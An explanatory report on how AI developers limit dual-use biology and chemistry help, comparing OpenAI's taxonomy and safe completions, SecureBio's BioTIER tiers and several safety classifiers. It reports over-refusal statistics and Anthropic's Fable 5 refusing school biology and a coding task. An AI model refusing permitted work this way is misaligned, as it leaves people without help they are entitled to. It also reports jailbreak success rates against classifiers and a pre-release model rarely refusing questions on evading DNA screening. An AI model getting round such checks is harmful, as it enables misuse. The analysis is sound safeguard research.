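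The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by a broad rule, known as the general purpose criterion, rather than by its lists of chemicals. The Australia Group's *Fighting the spread of chemical and biological weapons* (2007) quotes the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Such a chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, research or medicine, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

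Chlorine shows why the treaty needs both parts. It is on none of the schedules, because water companies and factories use enormous amounts of it, yet using it to poison people is just as illegal as using a Schedule 1 chemical. A list alone would have missed it, along with any poison invented after the treaty was negotiated. The criterion also means that a laboratory with a few grams of a scheduled chemical for medical research does not have a chemical weapon.

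The weakness of relying on intentions is that inspectors cannot observe them. The treaty partly compensates with limits on type and quantity, which can be checked. If a company says it makes a chemical for pest control, inspectors can compare the amount in its tanks with the amount pest control would plausibly need.

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits assisting anyone with a banned activity, but it doesn't list forbidden lessons, and it protects the exchange of scientific information for permitted purposes. A toxicology lecturer can therefore teach medical students how nerve poisons affect the body, but giving the same explanation to someone the lecturer knows is building a weapon could amount to assistance.

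The treaty's definition of a toxic chemical covers harm to people and animals but not to plants, so it excludes a weedkiller that damages only plants. By contrast, the Australia Group's booklet includes organisms and toxins used to damage crops among biological weapons.

### Thresholds for farm chemicals

Farmers legitimately buy pesticides and fertilisers that other people could use to cause harm. Laws on these products often set a numerical limit rather than rely on judging the buyer's purpose.

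Rules often set a concentration threshold above which only qualified people may buy or use a product. The US Environmental Protection Agency reserves certain pesticides for certified applicators and people they supervise, and for some active ingredients the restriction depends on the product's concentration. The European Union's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors bars the general public from buying ammonium nitrate fertiliser with a nitrogen content above a set limit. Farmers, including part-time ones, can still buy it as professional users, and sellers must report suspicious transactions.

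Quantity thresholds usually trigger a duty rather than a ban. Under US emergency planning law, a site that holds more than a set amount of a listed hazardous substance must notify the authorities, and the list includes some pesticides. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly uses quantities to decide which factories must declare their production.

Regulators like these rules because a shopkeeper can read a percentage off a label and an inspector can weigh a sack. The rules also allow a graded response, in which the weakest products are on open sale and the strongest need a certificate. But they apply to buying, storing and using chemicals, and knowledge can't be measured by concentration or weight. A long answer about why fertiliser needs careful storage might be entirely harmless, while a single sentence of practical advice could matter a great deal. An AI developer can copy the graded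 response but needs another way to measure what it grades.

### What carries over to a chatbot?

The EAR's exclusion for teaching is hard to apply to a chatbot because it depends on where the teaching happens, and a chatbot doesn't teach in a particular place. A company that sells an AI tutor looks more like the business that offers private courses on machine tools than like a university. If a university used the tutor in a listed course, it might argue that the tutor's answers were part of the instruction. The Bureau's 2016 answers predate modern chatbots and do not settle the point. This hardly matters for schools, since nearly everything pupils learn is already published.

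The EAR exclude published information, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook releases nothing they control. But an answer that it works out for a single user is not obviously "published", even if every fact in it came from a library. The practical reason for the exclusion is that governments can't recall a book, and this reason is weaker for a model because its developer can change what it explains. Still, refusing to tell a pupil what the class textbook says protects nobody. It seems sensible to treat publication as good evidence, but not proof, that an answer provides little uplift, because a model can gather scattered facts and fit them to a user's particular problem.

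Export licensing also relies on knowing the recipient, and a chatbot provider often has only a user's email address. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a licence requirement depends on whether someone actually reveals technology to foreign persons, not on whether they have access to it. On that reading, making a model available would not export everything it could explain.

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to whole models. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that a directive of 12 June required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The directive restricted access by nationality, whatever the subject, so a foreign student could not use either model even to ask about photosynthesis. Anthropic disputed the rationale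 but took both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The narrow meaning of "required" is more useful for writing rules for a biology or chemistry tutor, because it covers only the part of an answer that makes the dangerous result possible, not the shared science. But the product X example assumes that experts can separate D and E from A, B and C. In biology, the sensitive part may be how several ordinary steps fit together, in which case there is no separate piece to withhold.

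The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of type and quantity also has a rough equivalent in conversation. An AI tutor can't verify that a user is revising for an exam, but it can compare the request with what someone revising would plausibly need. A pupil may well need to know why a reaction gives off heat but is unlikely to need the settings for an industrial plant.

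## Where have AI developers drawn the line?

AI developers need a rule on how much a system may explain to whoever asks, which the research policies did not include. OpenAI outlines its rule in system cards, the reports it publishes on the abilities and safeguards of new models. Anthropic took a different approach and at one point blocked almost all biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests OpenAI's models before release, has proposed its own scheme.

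### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) accompanied the first system that the company treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it added the safeguards as a precaution. To decide what to withhold, its staff and outside experts mapped the stages of a biological attack. They looked for steps that an attacker could not skip and where AI would help a great deal. They then wrote a taxonomy with three main categories:

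- Biological weaponization is help that OpenAI associates with real weapons work and that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders.
- High-risk dual-use biology is any help that gives meaningful uplift in designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a "self-replicating biological agent", even if the aim is a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual-use biology consists of general explanations and overviews that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory or computational research, or to acquire materials for high-risk work.

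OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

The two dual-use categories differ mainly in whether the help is actionable. A pupil might ask why flu vaccine manufacturers grow live virus, while a technician at one of them might ask why the latest batch grew badly. Both questions are about the same virus and vaccine, and neither person means harm. But the pupil needs an explanation, which is low-risk, while the technician needs troubleshooting, which is high-risk. OpenAI thinks help with weaponization, by contrast, has almost no honest use, so the model should refuse it however little detail the user wants.

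OpenAI's definition of high-risk biology is very broad if taken literally. Yeast is a self-replicating biological agent, and so are the bacteria that some farmers add to soil to help beans grow. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to restrict advice on either, since it wrote the taxonomy for content related to biological threats. The words "meaningfully uplifting" have to exclude many harmless cases, and the published definition doesn't explain how.

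### Limiting the answer instead of refusing

A rule about detail is hard to apply if a model can only answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Given two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material, o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, because it had been trained to judge requests by their apparent intent.

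With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe completions, a training method based on the safety of the model's answers. The model answers harmless questions in full. If a topic is restricted, it gives a general answer without operational detail. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it declines, explains why and suggests alternatives.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, changing the test from whether the user was seeking instructions to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The new test is close to a test of uplift. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods. The user's purpose still matters in one case, when they state a clear intention to do harm. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

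During training, the model writes answers to practice requests, and other models give each answer a score for helpfulness (*h*) and a score for safety (*s*), both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

The technician's question about the failed batch might produce the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
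|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full laboratory procedure | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe answer scores low overall, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but also scores very low, so the model learns to give the most useful answer the policy allows.

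### Do safe completions work?

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. The prompts were about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT traffic, and AI graders scored the answers.

GPT-5 Thinking answered dual-use prompts safely 9 percentage points more often than o3. It was also safer and more helpful on 620 further prompts related to biological risk. Graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In a separate exercise, testers who had doctorates or were studying for them tried to get dangerous biological help from both models. OpenAI reports that they judged GPT-5 Thinking safer in 60% of comparisons.

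These results are encouraging, but GPT-5 Thinking and o3 also differ in design, training data and general ability. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the method, and its results are more modest. On the biology prompts, the two versions were equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 and general safety advice 2, so some of that gain may come from replacing bare refusals with safety advice rather than from providing more biological information.

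The controlled version trained on safe completions also did slightly worse on malicious requests about wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. They checked the AI graders by asking people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, these reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-training answer 30%, with the rest tied.

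Safe completions make sense for a product whose users are anonymous. A pupil and somebody planning harm can receive the same general explanation, and the pupil loses almost nothing. Mistakes should also be less serious, because a model that gets the level of detail wrong reveals slightly too much, whereas a model that can only answer or refuse reveals everything when it is wrong about the user.

The main worry is that a user could build up dangerous knowledge from safe answers, either by asking for a little more detail each time or by combining harmless answers from several conversations. OpenAI considers this risk low because ChatGPT Agent did not significantly improve novices' scores in one of the company's tests. People without a background in biology took two quizzes about dangerous agents, one with ChatGPT Agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one topic, the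 average score was 50.5% with the system and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the system and 37.8% without it.

This is weak evidence for such a reassuring conclusion. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect. Each quiz lasted an hour, but OpenAI expects a serious attempt at misuse to take weeks or months of questions. Models have also become much more capable since July 2025.

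Safe completions do little for the technician, who already knows the general explanation. They also require the model to decide, in every answer, where an explanation turns into a procedure. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious alternative, which keeps the existing boundary for refusals but makes them explanatory and constructive. This avoids the risk of a partial answer that goes too far, but a pupil whose harmless question falls on the wrong side of the boundary still gets no answer.

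### What changed in 2026

GPT-5's system card repeated the three categories unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, draws the line by type of work. OpenAI trains the model to withhold help with high-risk workflows that are common in developing a biological weapon, and with dual-use research on dangerous agents. Its monitors also restrict help for the general public with tasks such as working out why an experiment with a respiratory virus failed, finding better ways to produce or alter a toxin, or running a restricted process on a larger scale.

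These examples all involve practical laboratory help, so the distinction between explaining and enabling remains, but the coverage has grown. The definition of high-risk biology published in 2025 did not obviously include toxins, because they don't replicate. The first stage of monitoring checked only for biology in 2025, but the 2026 system also covers chemistry. A chemistry tutor built on a recent OpenAI model could therefore face restrictions that the original taxonomy didn't mention.

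OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, keeps the July examples but describes a more adjustable line. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a second, stricter boundary in high-risk situations, where it limits its answers to a wider range of dual-use questions. OpenAI can also move an account with worrying activity to a more restrictive configuration. The Trusted Access for Biology Research programme gives vetted organisations some of the dual-use help that the public cannot get, but not the most dangerous kinds. Age seems to make no difference to these limits, since the areas in which OpenAI lists stricter rules for under-18s, such as self-harm and eating disorders, do not include dual-use science.

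The models' behaviour has changed more than the policy's wording. OpenAI tests each model, without its monitors, on severe, dual-use and benign biology prompts. The prompts include attempts by expert testers to get dangerous answers, so the scores do not measure how the models behave in ordinary traffic.

| Model | Safe on severe prompts | Safe on dual-use prompts | Benign prompts not over-refused |
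|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 refused about three in ten of the benign prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about one in a hundred but was slightly less safe. Astra was then much safer but refused slightly more often. A deployer that tested its biology tutor on one of these models would need to test it again on the next, even if OpenAI's policy had not changed.

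OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version, tested without its biological classifiers, rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI had given evading screening as an example of weaponization in 2025. After SecureBio reported the finding, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all such requests. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the classifiers would have stopped requests that the model itself did not refuse.

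### Where experts disagree

OpenAI acknowledges in the ChatGPT Agent card, under the heading "Policy Gray Areas", that its policy may conflict with expert assessments because experts have not reached full consensus, particularly on dual-use technologies. Some high-risk content might therefore get through, but OpenAI thought the model was more likely to refuse harmless questions because its policy erred on the side of caution. It repeated this statement for GPT-5. A month before the ChatGPT Agent card appeared, OpenAI had announced that its default for the general public would be intentionally cautious.

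Sixteen experts with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous biological help from ChatGPT Agent, and found some of the excess caution that OpenAI had predicted. They also flagged 69 sets of conversations as safe but worth a second look, and in 25 of these they thought the model had been unnecessarily conservative. These figures don't give a rate of over-refusal, because the testers were looking for dangerous answers and reported the safe conversations along the way.

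Caution is reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic, but while experts disagree, it burdens users with harmless questions, who have no part in settling the disagreement. OpenAI's programme for vetted organisations helps only some of these users.

### SecureBio's three tiers

SecureBio's scheme forms part of BioTIER, the set of test prompts from Marshall and colleagues. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts the prompts into three tiers, according to who should get an answer:

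- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers the most dangerous information, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse everyone.
- Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern (149 prompts) covers research knowledge that someone could misuse, such as detailed information on general methods of virus engineering. Models should refuse the public but answer verified researchers.
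- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including general questions that come close to risky topics. Models should always answer.

As the one exception to "everyone," Marshall and colleagues would let specially vetted biosecurity experts see answers in the top tier to check which dangerous abilities remain after a developer has tried to remove them.

Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval to enter the set. They varied the tone and framing so that a model couldn't pass by refusing every prompt that contained an alarming word. Requiring consensus makes the tiers more trustworthy, but it also excludes questions on which the specialists couldn't agree. BioTIER therefore can't settle the grey areas that OpenAI describes, and a model could do very well on it and still handle them badly.

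| Feature | OpenAI | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology and chemistry | Biology, with an optional tag for select agents |
| Kind of help | Weaponization help refused; practical laboratory help restricted | Each topic assigned to a tier in advance |
| Detail | Decides between the two dual-use categories | Separates general questions in the lowest tier from detailed ones above |
| Purpose | A stated intention to harm leads to refusal | Not a criterion, though the tiers reflect scientific need |
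| User | More help for vetted organisations, less for flagged accounts | Middle tier open to verified researchers |

Both schemes leave textbook explanations open to everyone and deny help with evading biosecurity controls, even to ordinary verified researchers. Both would also give vetted researchers access to much of the material between these extremes. Neither scheme classes a question as dangerous just because of its subject or the organism it names, so a farm adviser could explain how a crop disease spreads.

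SecureBio and OpenAI differ on what a model should do when an ordinary user asks a detailed dual-use question. SecureBio assigns the question to a tier before any model sees it, and the model should refuse to answer. OpenAI evaluates the answer, so its model may give a general explanation without the procedure. BioTIER's scoring counts a reply that avoids the substance of the question as a refusal, but may not count a useful general explanation as one.

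This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of the prompts it should have refused in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, even though OpenAI considered the policy behind the model cautious. OpenAI notes that, according to SecureBio, the remaining answers varied considerably in risk, so some may have been harmless overviews and others real failures.

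## How well can a classifier apply the line?

OpenAI and SecureBio have written rules for what models should withhold, but no staff could check every message a popular assistant handles. Developers therefore train classifiers to apply such rules automatically. A classifier learns the rules from examples, so it can misapply them even when they are clearly worded.

### From written rules to a classifier

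The basic method comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes classifiers that guarded earlier Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic first wrote a constitution for the classifiers, which listed classes of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and classes to block, such as recipes for mustard gas.

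Anthropic next used Claude to write many imaginary requests and answers for every class in the constitution, then varied their language and style. Synthetic examples are useful because real dangerous requests are rare, and because each example comes with a label, so one that Claude wrote to illustrate a blocked class counts as blocked.

In training, the classifier scores how likely each example is to belong to a blocked class. When the score differs from the label, the training program slightly adjusts the classifier's weights. After enough examples, the classifier can score messages that were not in its training data. Anthropic trained one classifier for users' requests and another for Claude's answers. To reduce false positives, it also trained them on harmless queries from a contractor.

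The developer has to choose a threshold score above which the system will act. It tests different thresholds on labelled examples that it kept out of the training. With invented numbers, a threshold of 0.9 might catch 70 of 100 dangerous requests and flag one harmless request in 1,000, while a threshold of 0.5 might catch 95 but flag 20 in 1,000. The better choice depends on how the developer weighs missing a dangerous request against blocking a pupil's harmless one.

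The weak point is turning rules into examples. Suppose a constitution allows general explanations and forbids detailed procedures, but every synthetic example is either a short overview or a complete laboratory manual. The classifier will probably handle both extremes well, but how it treats everything in between will depend largely on chance.

Anthropic's prototype classifiers resisted misuse well, but they refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power. In a test of an improved version, 10,000 prompts written to defeat safeguards succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. Four participants in a week-long public trial still got Claude with the improved classifiers to answer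 all eight forbidden questions.

The rise of 0.38 points amounts to about 19 conversations in Anthropic's sample of 5,000, and Anthropic reports that it was not statistically significant. Chance could therefore explain the rise, but the true rise could also be twice as large, because a margin of error around 0.38 that includes zero also includes 0.76. The sample came from general traffic, so it doesn't measure how many extra refusals biology students met. Anthropic has since developed a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which adds probes.

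### Harmless twins

Classifiers tend to learn shortcuts. If every training example that mentions chlorine gas is dangerous, a classifier can do well in training by flagging the words "chlorine gas", and it will then block a pupil's essay on the First World War. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a classifier that anyone can download, describes a systematic remedy. The developers paired each harmful subcategory in the classifier's constitution with a harmless one that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose.

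The twin of a request about committing arson, for example, might be a question about investigating a suspicious fire. Words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point" belong in both, so they no longer help the classifier tell the two apart. The method needs very narrow categories, because nobody could write a single harmless counterpart to "violence". HaloGuard's constitution therefore has 2,940 subcategories.

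The developers distinguish two sorts of false positive. A boundary false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags because it is close to the line, such as a question about chemical safety. A baseline false positive is an ordinary request that is nowhere near the line but is still flagged, perhaps because of odd formatting or an aggressive tone. Of the 1.26 million examples in the data, 48% are harmless requests near the line, which address the first problem, 17% are everyday requests, which address the second, and 35% are harmful.

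An early version of the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a warning sign in itself, because the developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless examples too.

On average across seven public benchmarks, the smaller of HaloGuard's two versions flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger version flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. Both did better overall than the other downloadable classifiers compared, some of them far larger, and the developers attribute most of the apparent misses to labelling errors in the benchmarks. But the benchmarks cover general subjects such as toxic conversation, so the results are weak evidence of how well HaloGuard would classify virology prompts. HaloGuard's constitution also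 deliberately permits only a narrow range of content around chemical and biological weapons, including laboratory safety, history and chemistry teaching without operational detail.

Twins also have a limit that more data can't remove. A classifier can learn from them to recognise purpose only when the wording reveals it, as in a question about fire investigation. In Wybitul's example of antibodies and viral surface proteins, the student and the person planning harm use identical words. Twins for that case would be the same sentence with opposite labels, from which a classifier can't learn anything.

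### OpenAI's two stages

OpenAI divided the screening between two models when it released ChatGPT Agent in 2025. A fast topic classifier checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a second model reasons about where it falls in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats, and that classification determines whether the user may see it. The checks cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

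The two stages correspond roughly to the two rules that a school's biology tutor needs. The first checks a message's subject and the second applies the hazard line. But here a message about biology gets closer inspection, whereas in the tutor it becomes eligible for an answer.

| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topic classifier | Resembles ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
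| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 95%. At the measured rates, for every 1,000 biology-related items, the classifier passes on 960 and misses 40. It also passes on about 340 items unrelated to biology. These mostly use extra computing time, because the second stage can still clear them, but the 40 missed items never reach that stage. A developer therefore has good reason to favour recall over precision in the topic classifier.

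The test for the second stage was much harder. Biology experts labelled a set of examples that included dangerous material an earlier version of the monitor had missed, along with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. The monitor ought to do better on ordinary material, but the borderline cases matter most to a biology tutor. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the test set was dangerous, but if it was half, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples.

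### Why the two recalls cannot be multiplied

It is tempting to multiply 0.960 by 0.838 and conclude that the system catches about 80% of dangerous content. For a single item that has to set off both stages, the correct calculation is:

*recall of the system* = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the share of dangerous items that the topic classifier passes on, and *b* is the share of those that the reasoning monitor then flags. OpenAI published neither number. Its 0.960 is the recall for all biology, most of it harmless, and dangerous biology might be easier or harder to recognise as biology. Its 0.838 comes from hard cases that were not a sample of what the topic classifier passes on. The system also checks a conversation at several points, so it can miss a request and still catch the answer. The true figure could be well above or below 80%.

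In July 2026, OpenAI measured the whole system for GPT-5.6 at once. The new test set combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to identify, and synthetic examples. For biology, the two stages together had a recall of 94.8% overall, 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers. By then, two of the three GPT-5.6 models also had topic classifiers that work from activations, and a flag from any topic classifier sent content to the second stage.

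OpenAI doesn't explain how the overall figure relates to the other two. Presumably a conversation counts as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, and if the misses were independent, both checks would miss only about 1.3% of dangerous conversations (12.3% of 10.3%). They missed 5.2%, about four times as many. The two checks probably tend to miss the same conversations, as one would expect when the same models perform both. Adding another check of the same kind may therefore help less than one would expect from its recall.

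The 2026 figures come from different test material, so they don't show how much the system has improved since 2025. They also leave out precision. A monitor that blocked every biology question would have a recall of 100%, so a school choosing a model for its tutor can't tell from these figures how often the monitor will interrupt its pupils.

Refusal rates vary in independent tests. SecureBio reports that the top-performing models on BioTIER use both training and external safeguards to refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't show how much the classifiers contribute.

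### When almost every request is harmless

In the example of 10,000 requests, one in 1,000 was dangerous, and a false positive rate of 0.5% made most of the flags wrong. Now suppose that dangerous requests are ten times rarer, so an assistant that receives one million requests gets 100 dangerous ones. If its classifier has a recall of 95%, it catches 95 of them and misses five. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate. All the numbers here are assumptions.

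| False positive rate | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 95 | About 500 | 16% |
| 5% | 95 | About 50,000 | 0.19% |

A classifier with a 5% false positive rate classifies 95% of requests correctly, but only about one in 530 of its flags is correct. If a human reviewer spent two minutes on each flag, this classifier would create about 1,670 hours of work, roughly a working year, while the one with the lower rate would create about 20 hours.

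The general formula is:

*precision* = *rd* / (*rd* + *f*(1 − *d*))

In this formula, *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous. When *d* is as small as one in 10,000, improving recall hardly affects precision. In the first row of the table, raising recall from 95% to 100% lifts precision from 16% to 17%, while halving the false positive rate lifts it to 28%. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

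Using two stages makes such low rates easier to reach. Suppose a topic classifier passes on 2% of the harmless requests, about 20,000, and a reasoning monitor wrongly flags 2.5% of those. That produces 500 false positives, as many as a single classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05%, though neither stage is nearly that accurate alone. However, nearly all of the 500 will concern biology, because the first stage rarely passes on requests about other subjects.

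At Anthropic's published increase of 0.38 percentage points, a classifier would refuse about 3,800 extra requests per million. If it also caught 95 dangerous requests, its precision would be about 2.4%. The rates for *HaloGuard 1.0* are close to the second row of the table. That comparison is a little unfair because benchmarks contain more awkward harmless prompts than everyday traffic does, but it gives deployers a reason to measure the rate on their own users' questions before switching on such a classifier.

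In a school, there may be no dangerous requests, in which case every flag is a false positive, however good the classifier is. For a pupil who asks 20 questions a week, a 5% false positive rate means one interruption a week, while a rate of 0.05% means one in about two years. The harm from a false positive depends on what the flag triggers. Slightly vaguer answers to 500 harmless questions are acceptable if the classifier also catches 95 dangerous requests, but suspending 500 accounts would be hard to defend.

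### Judging the action separately from the molecule

Safeguards in chemistry can use extra information, because a request often names a particular molecule that a program can look up and analyse. In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that assesses the molecule and the requested action separately. They designed it for language models connected to chemical software or laboratory equipment, where an answer can lead directly to an experiment.

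Researchers first audited 22 models. In separate conversations, they asked each model to identify a compound and to help make or obtain it. When asked to help make or obtain 100 compounds of concern, such as controlled drugs, the models gave substantive help in 75% of conversations. The rate was 73% when a model had mentioned the compound's legal status while identifying it and 78% when it had not, a difference that chance could explain. Whether a model recognised a controlled substance was therefore a poor guide to whether it would withhold help with making one.

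Shao and colleagues trained a small language model to sort requests into four kinds of action. Descriptive requests ask for information about a molecule, protective ones ask how to keep people safe from it, transformative ones ask for help in making or changing it, and acquisition requests ask how to get it. A separate set of programs checks the molecule against official registers, compares its structure and properties with those of known substances of concern, and predicts its effects on the body. The system then combines the results:

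- It allows descriptive and protective requests, whatever the molecule.
- It blocks requests to make or obtain a molecule that the checks have flagged.
- It allows requests to make or obtain an unflagged molecule if the evidence is complete, and otherwise holds them for review.

Suppose a pesticide is on one of the registers. A student who asks how it affects the nervous system gets an answer, and so does a farmer who asks what to do about a spill, but someone who asks for help making it does not. A biology classifier built the same way should handle the pupil's question about bird flu better, because the question mentions a dangerous effect without asking for help producing it.

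The main test paired 64 request templates with 492 compounds. Of these, 82 were substances that US authorities began controlling after 2016, and the other 410 were reference compounds.

| Request | Blocked | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Make or obtain a molecule of concern | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Make or obtain a reference molecule | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| Describe any molecule | 0.6% | 2.8% | 96.6% |
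| Protect people from any molecule | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These are very good results for teaching and safety advice. Training also made the action classifier much less sensitive to names. In a related test, inserting compound names into requests changed 11.4% of the untrained model's verdicts but only 0.06% of the trained model's.

The test is smaller than its 31,488 combinations make it seem, though, because the system made the same decision about a given molecule of concern every time. The 93.9% therefore means that it blocked 77 of 82 compounds. There were also few templates, and Shao and colleagues had examined their wording during development. Unfamiliar wording can make results much worse. A simpler method they tried caught 44 of 53 restricted requests with two false alarms, but on a set with unfamiliar phrasing it caught only 31 of 58 and wrongly stopped 22 of 197 harmless requests.

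All the mistakes on descriptive requests came from two templates, one about explaining the fields on a form for acquiring samples and the other about editing a text. The system wrongly restricted the question about the form for 47% of compounds, apparently because administrative language about obtaining a chemical resembles a request to obtain it. A laboratory manager who mostly asked such questions would be wrongly restricted far more often than the average rate.

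Working chemists would most notice the result in the table's second row, where the system blocked or delayed a quarter of the requests to make or obtain reference compounds. Most of these delays happened because the system could not confirm a compound's identity or find a complete record for it, so better registers should reduce them. Until then, somebody has to review the requests, nearly all of which will be harmless if most users are honest.

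Like lists, the molecular checks can miss new substances. Shao and colleagues tested a simpler version of the checks on past decisions to control a substance, giving it only the regulatory records from before each decision. It recognised 57 of 58 substances whose core structure appeared in earlier records, but only 33 of 49 with a new core structure. Adding predictions of biological activity did not improve the results overall. In the main test, official registers contributed to the flags on 59 of the 77 blocked compounds, so the system still depends heavily on regulators' earlier decisions.

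Shao and colleagues replayed the decisions through simulated tools and have not yet tested the system with live laboratory equipment. The system also checks only the request, not the answer. It allows descriptive questions about hazardous compounds, so a chemistry tutor built this way would still rely on the underlying model to keep its explanations general.

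## What happened when one company blocked almost all biology?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a classifier that blocked it from answering almost any question about biology and sent those questions to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic narrowed the block in August, and in November it reported another large drop in blocked requests. Fable is therefore an unusually well-documented example of how a developer drew a very broad hazard line and then revised it.

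### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want a model's help with very risky research and the models had become much better at real scientific work.

The main example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's models in Fable's class beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus. A classifier that looked only for questions about weapons would probably miss such a request, because gene therapy researchers ask for the same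 thing.

Anthropic also wanted to release Fable quickly. It later estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. The company expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline over time.

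### Questions about mitochondria

Journalists at The Verge soon tested Fable on school biology. It would not describe a cell membrane or explain what mitochondria do, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. It also would not answer questions about the causes of hay fever, how asthma drugs work or how antibiotic resistance develops. It occasionally answered a few basic questions, such as "What is DNA?" Opus 4.8 could fully answer nearly all the questions that Fable would not.

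Chemistry requests got through more easily, although Anthropic had announced that most of them would fall back too. Fable gave the journalists a brief introduction to the explosive TNT but didn't explain how to make it.

The block also affected work that is only partly biology. Rob Patro maintains a widely used program that measures gene activity from sequencing data. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes how he asked Fable to help rewrite the program in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. This was a programming task, but a detailed description of the program would have contained many genetics terms, which may have set off the classifier.

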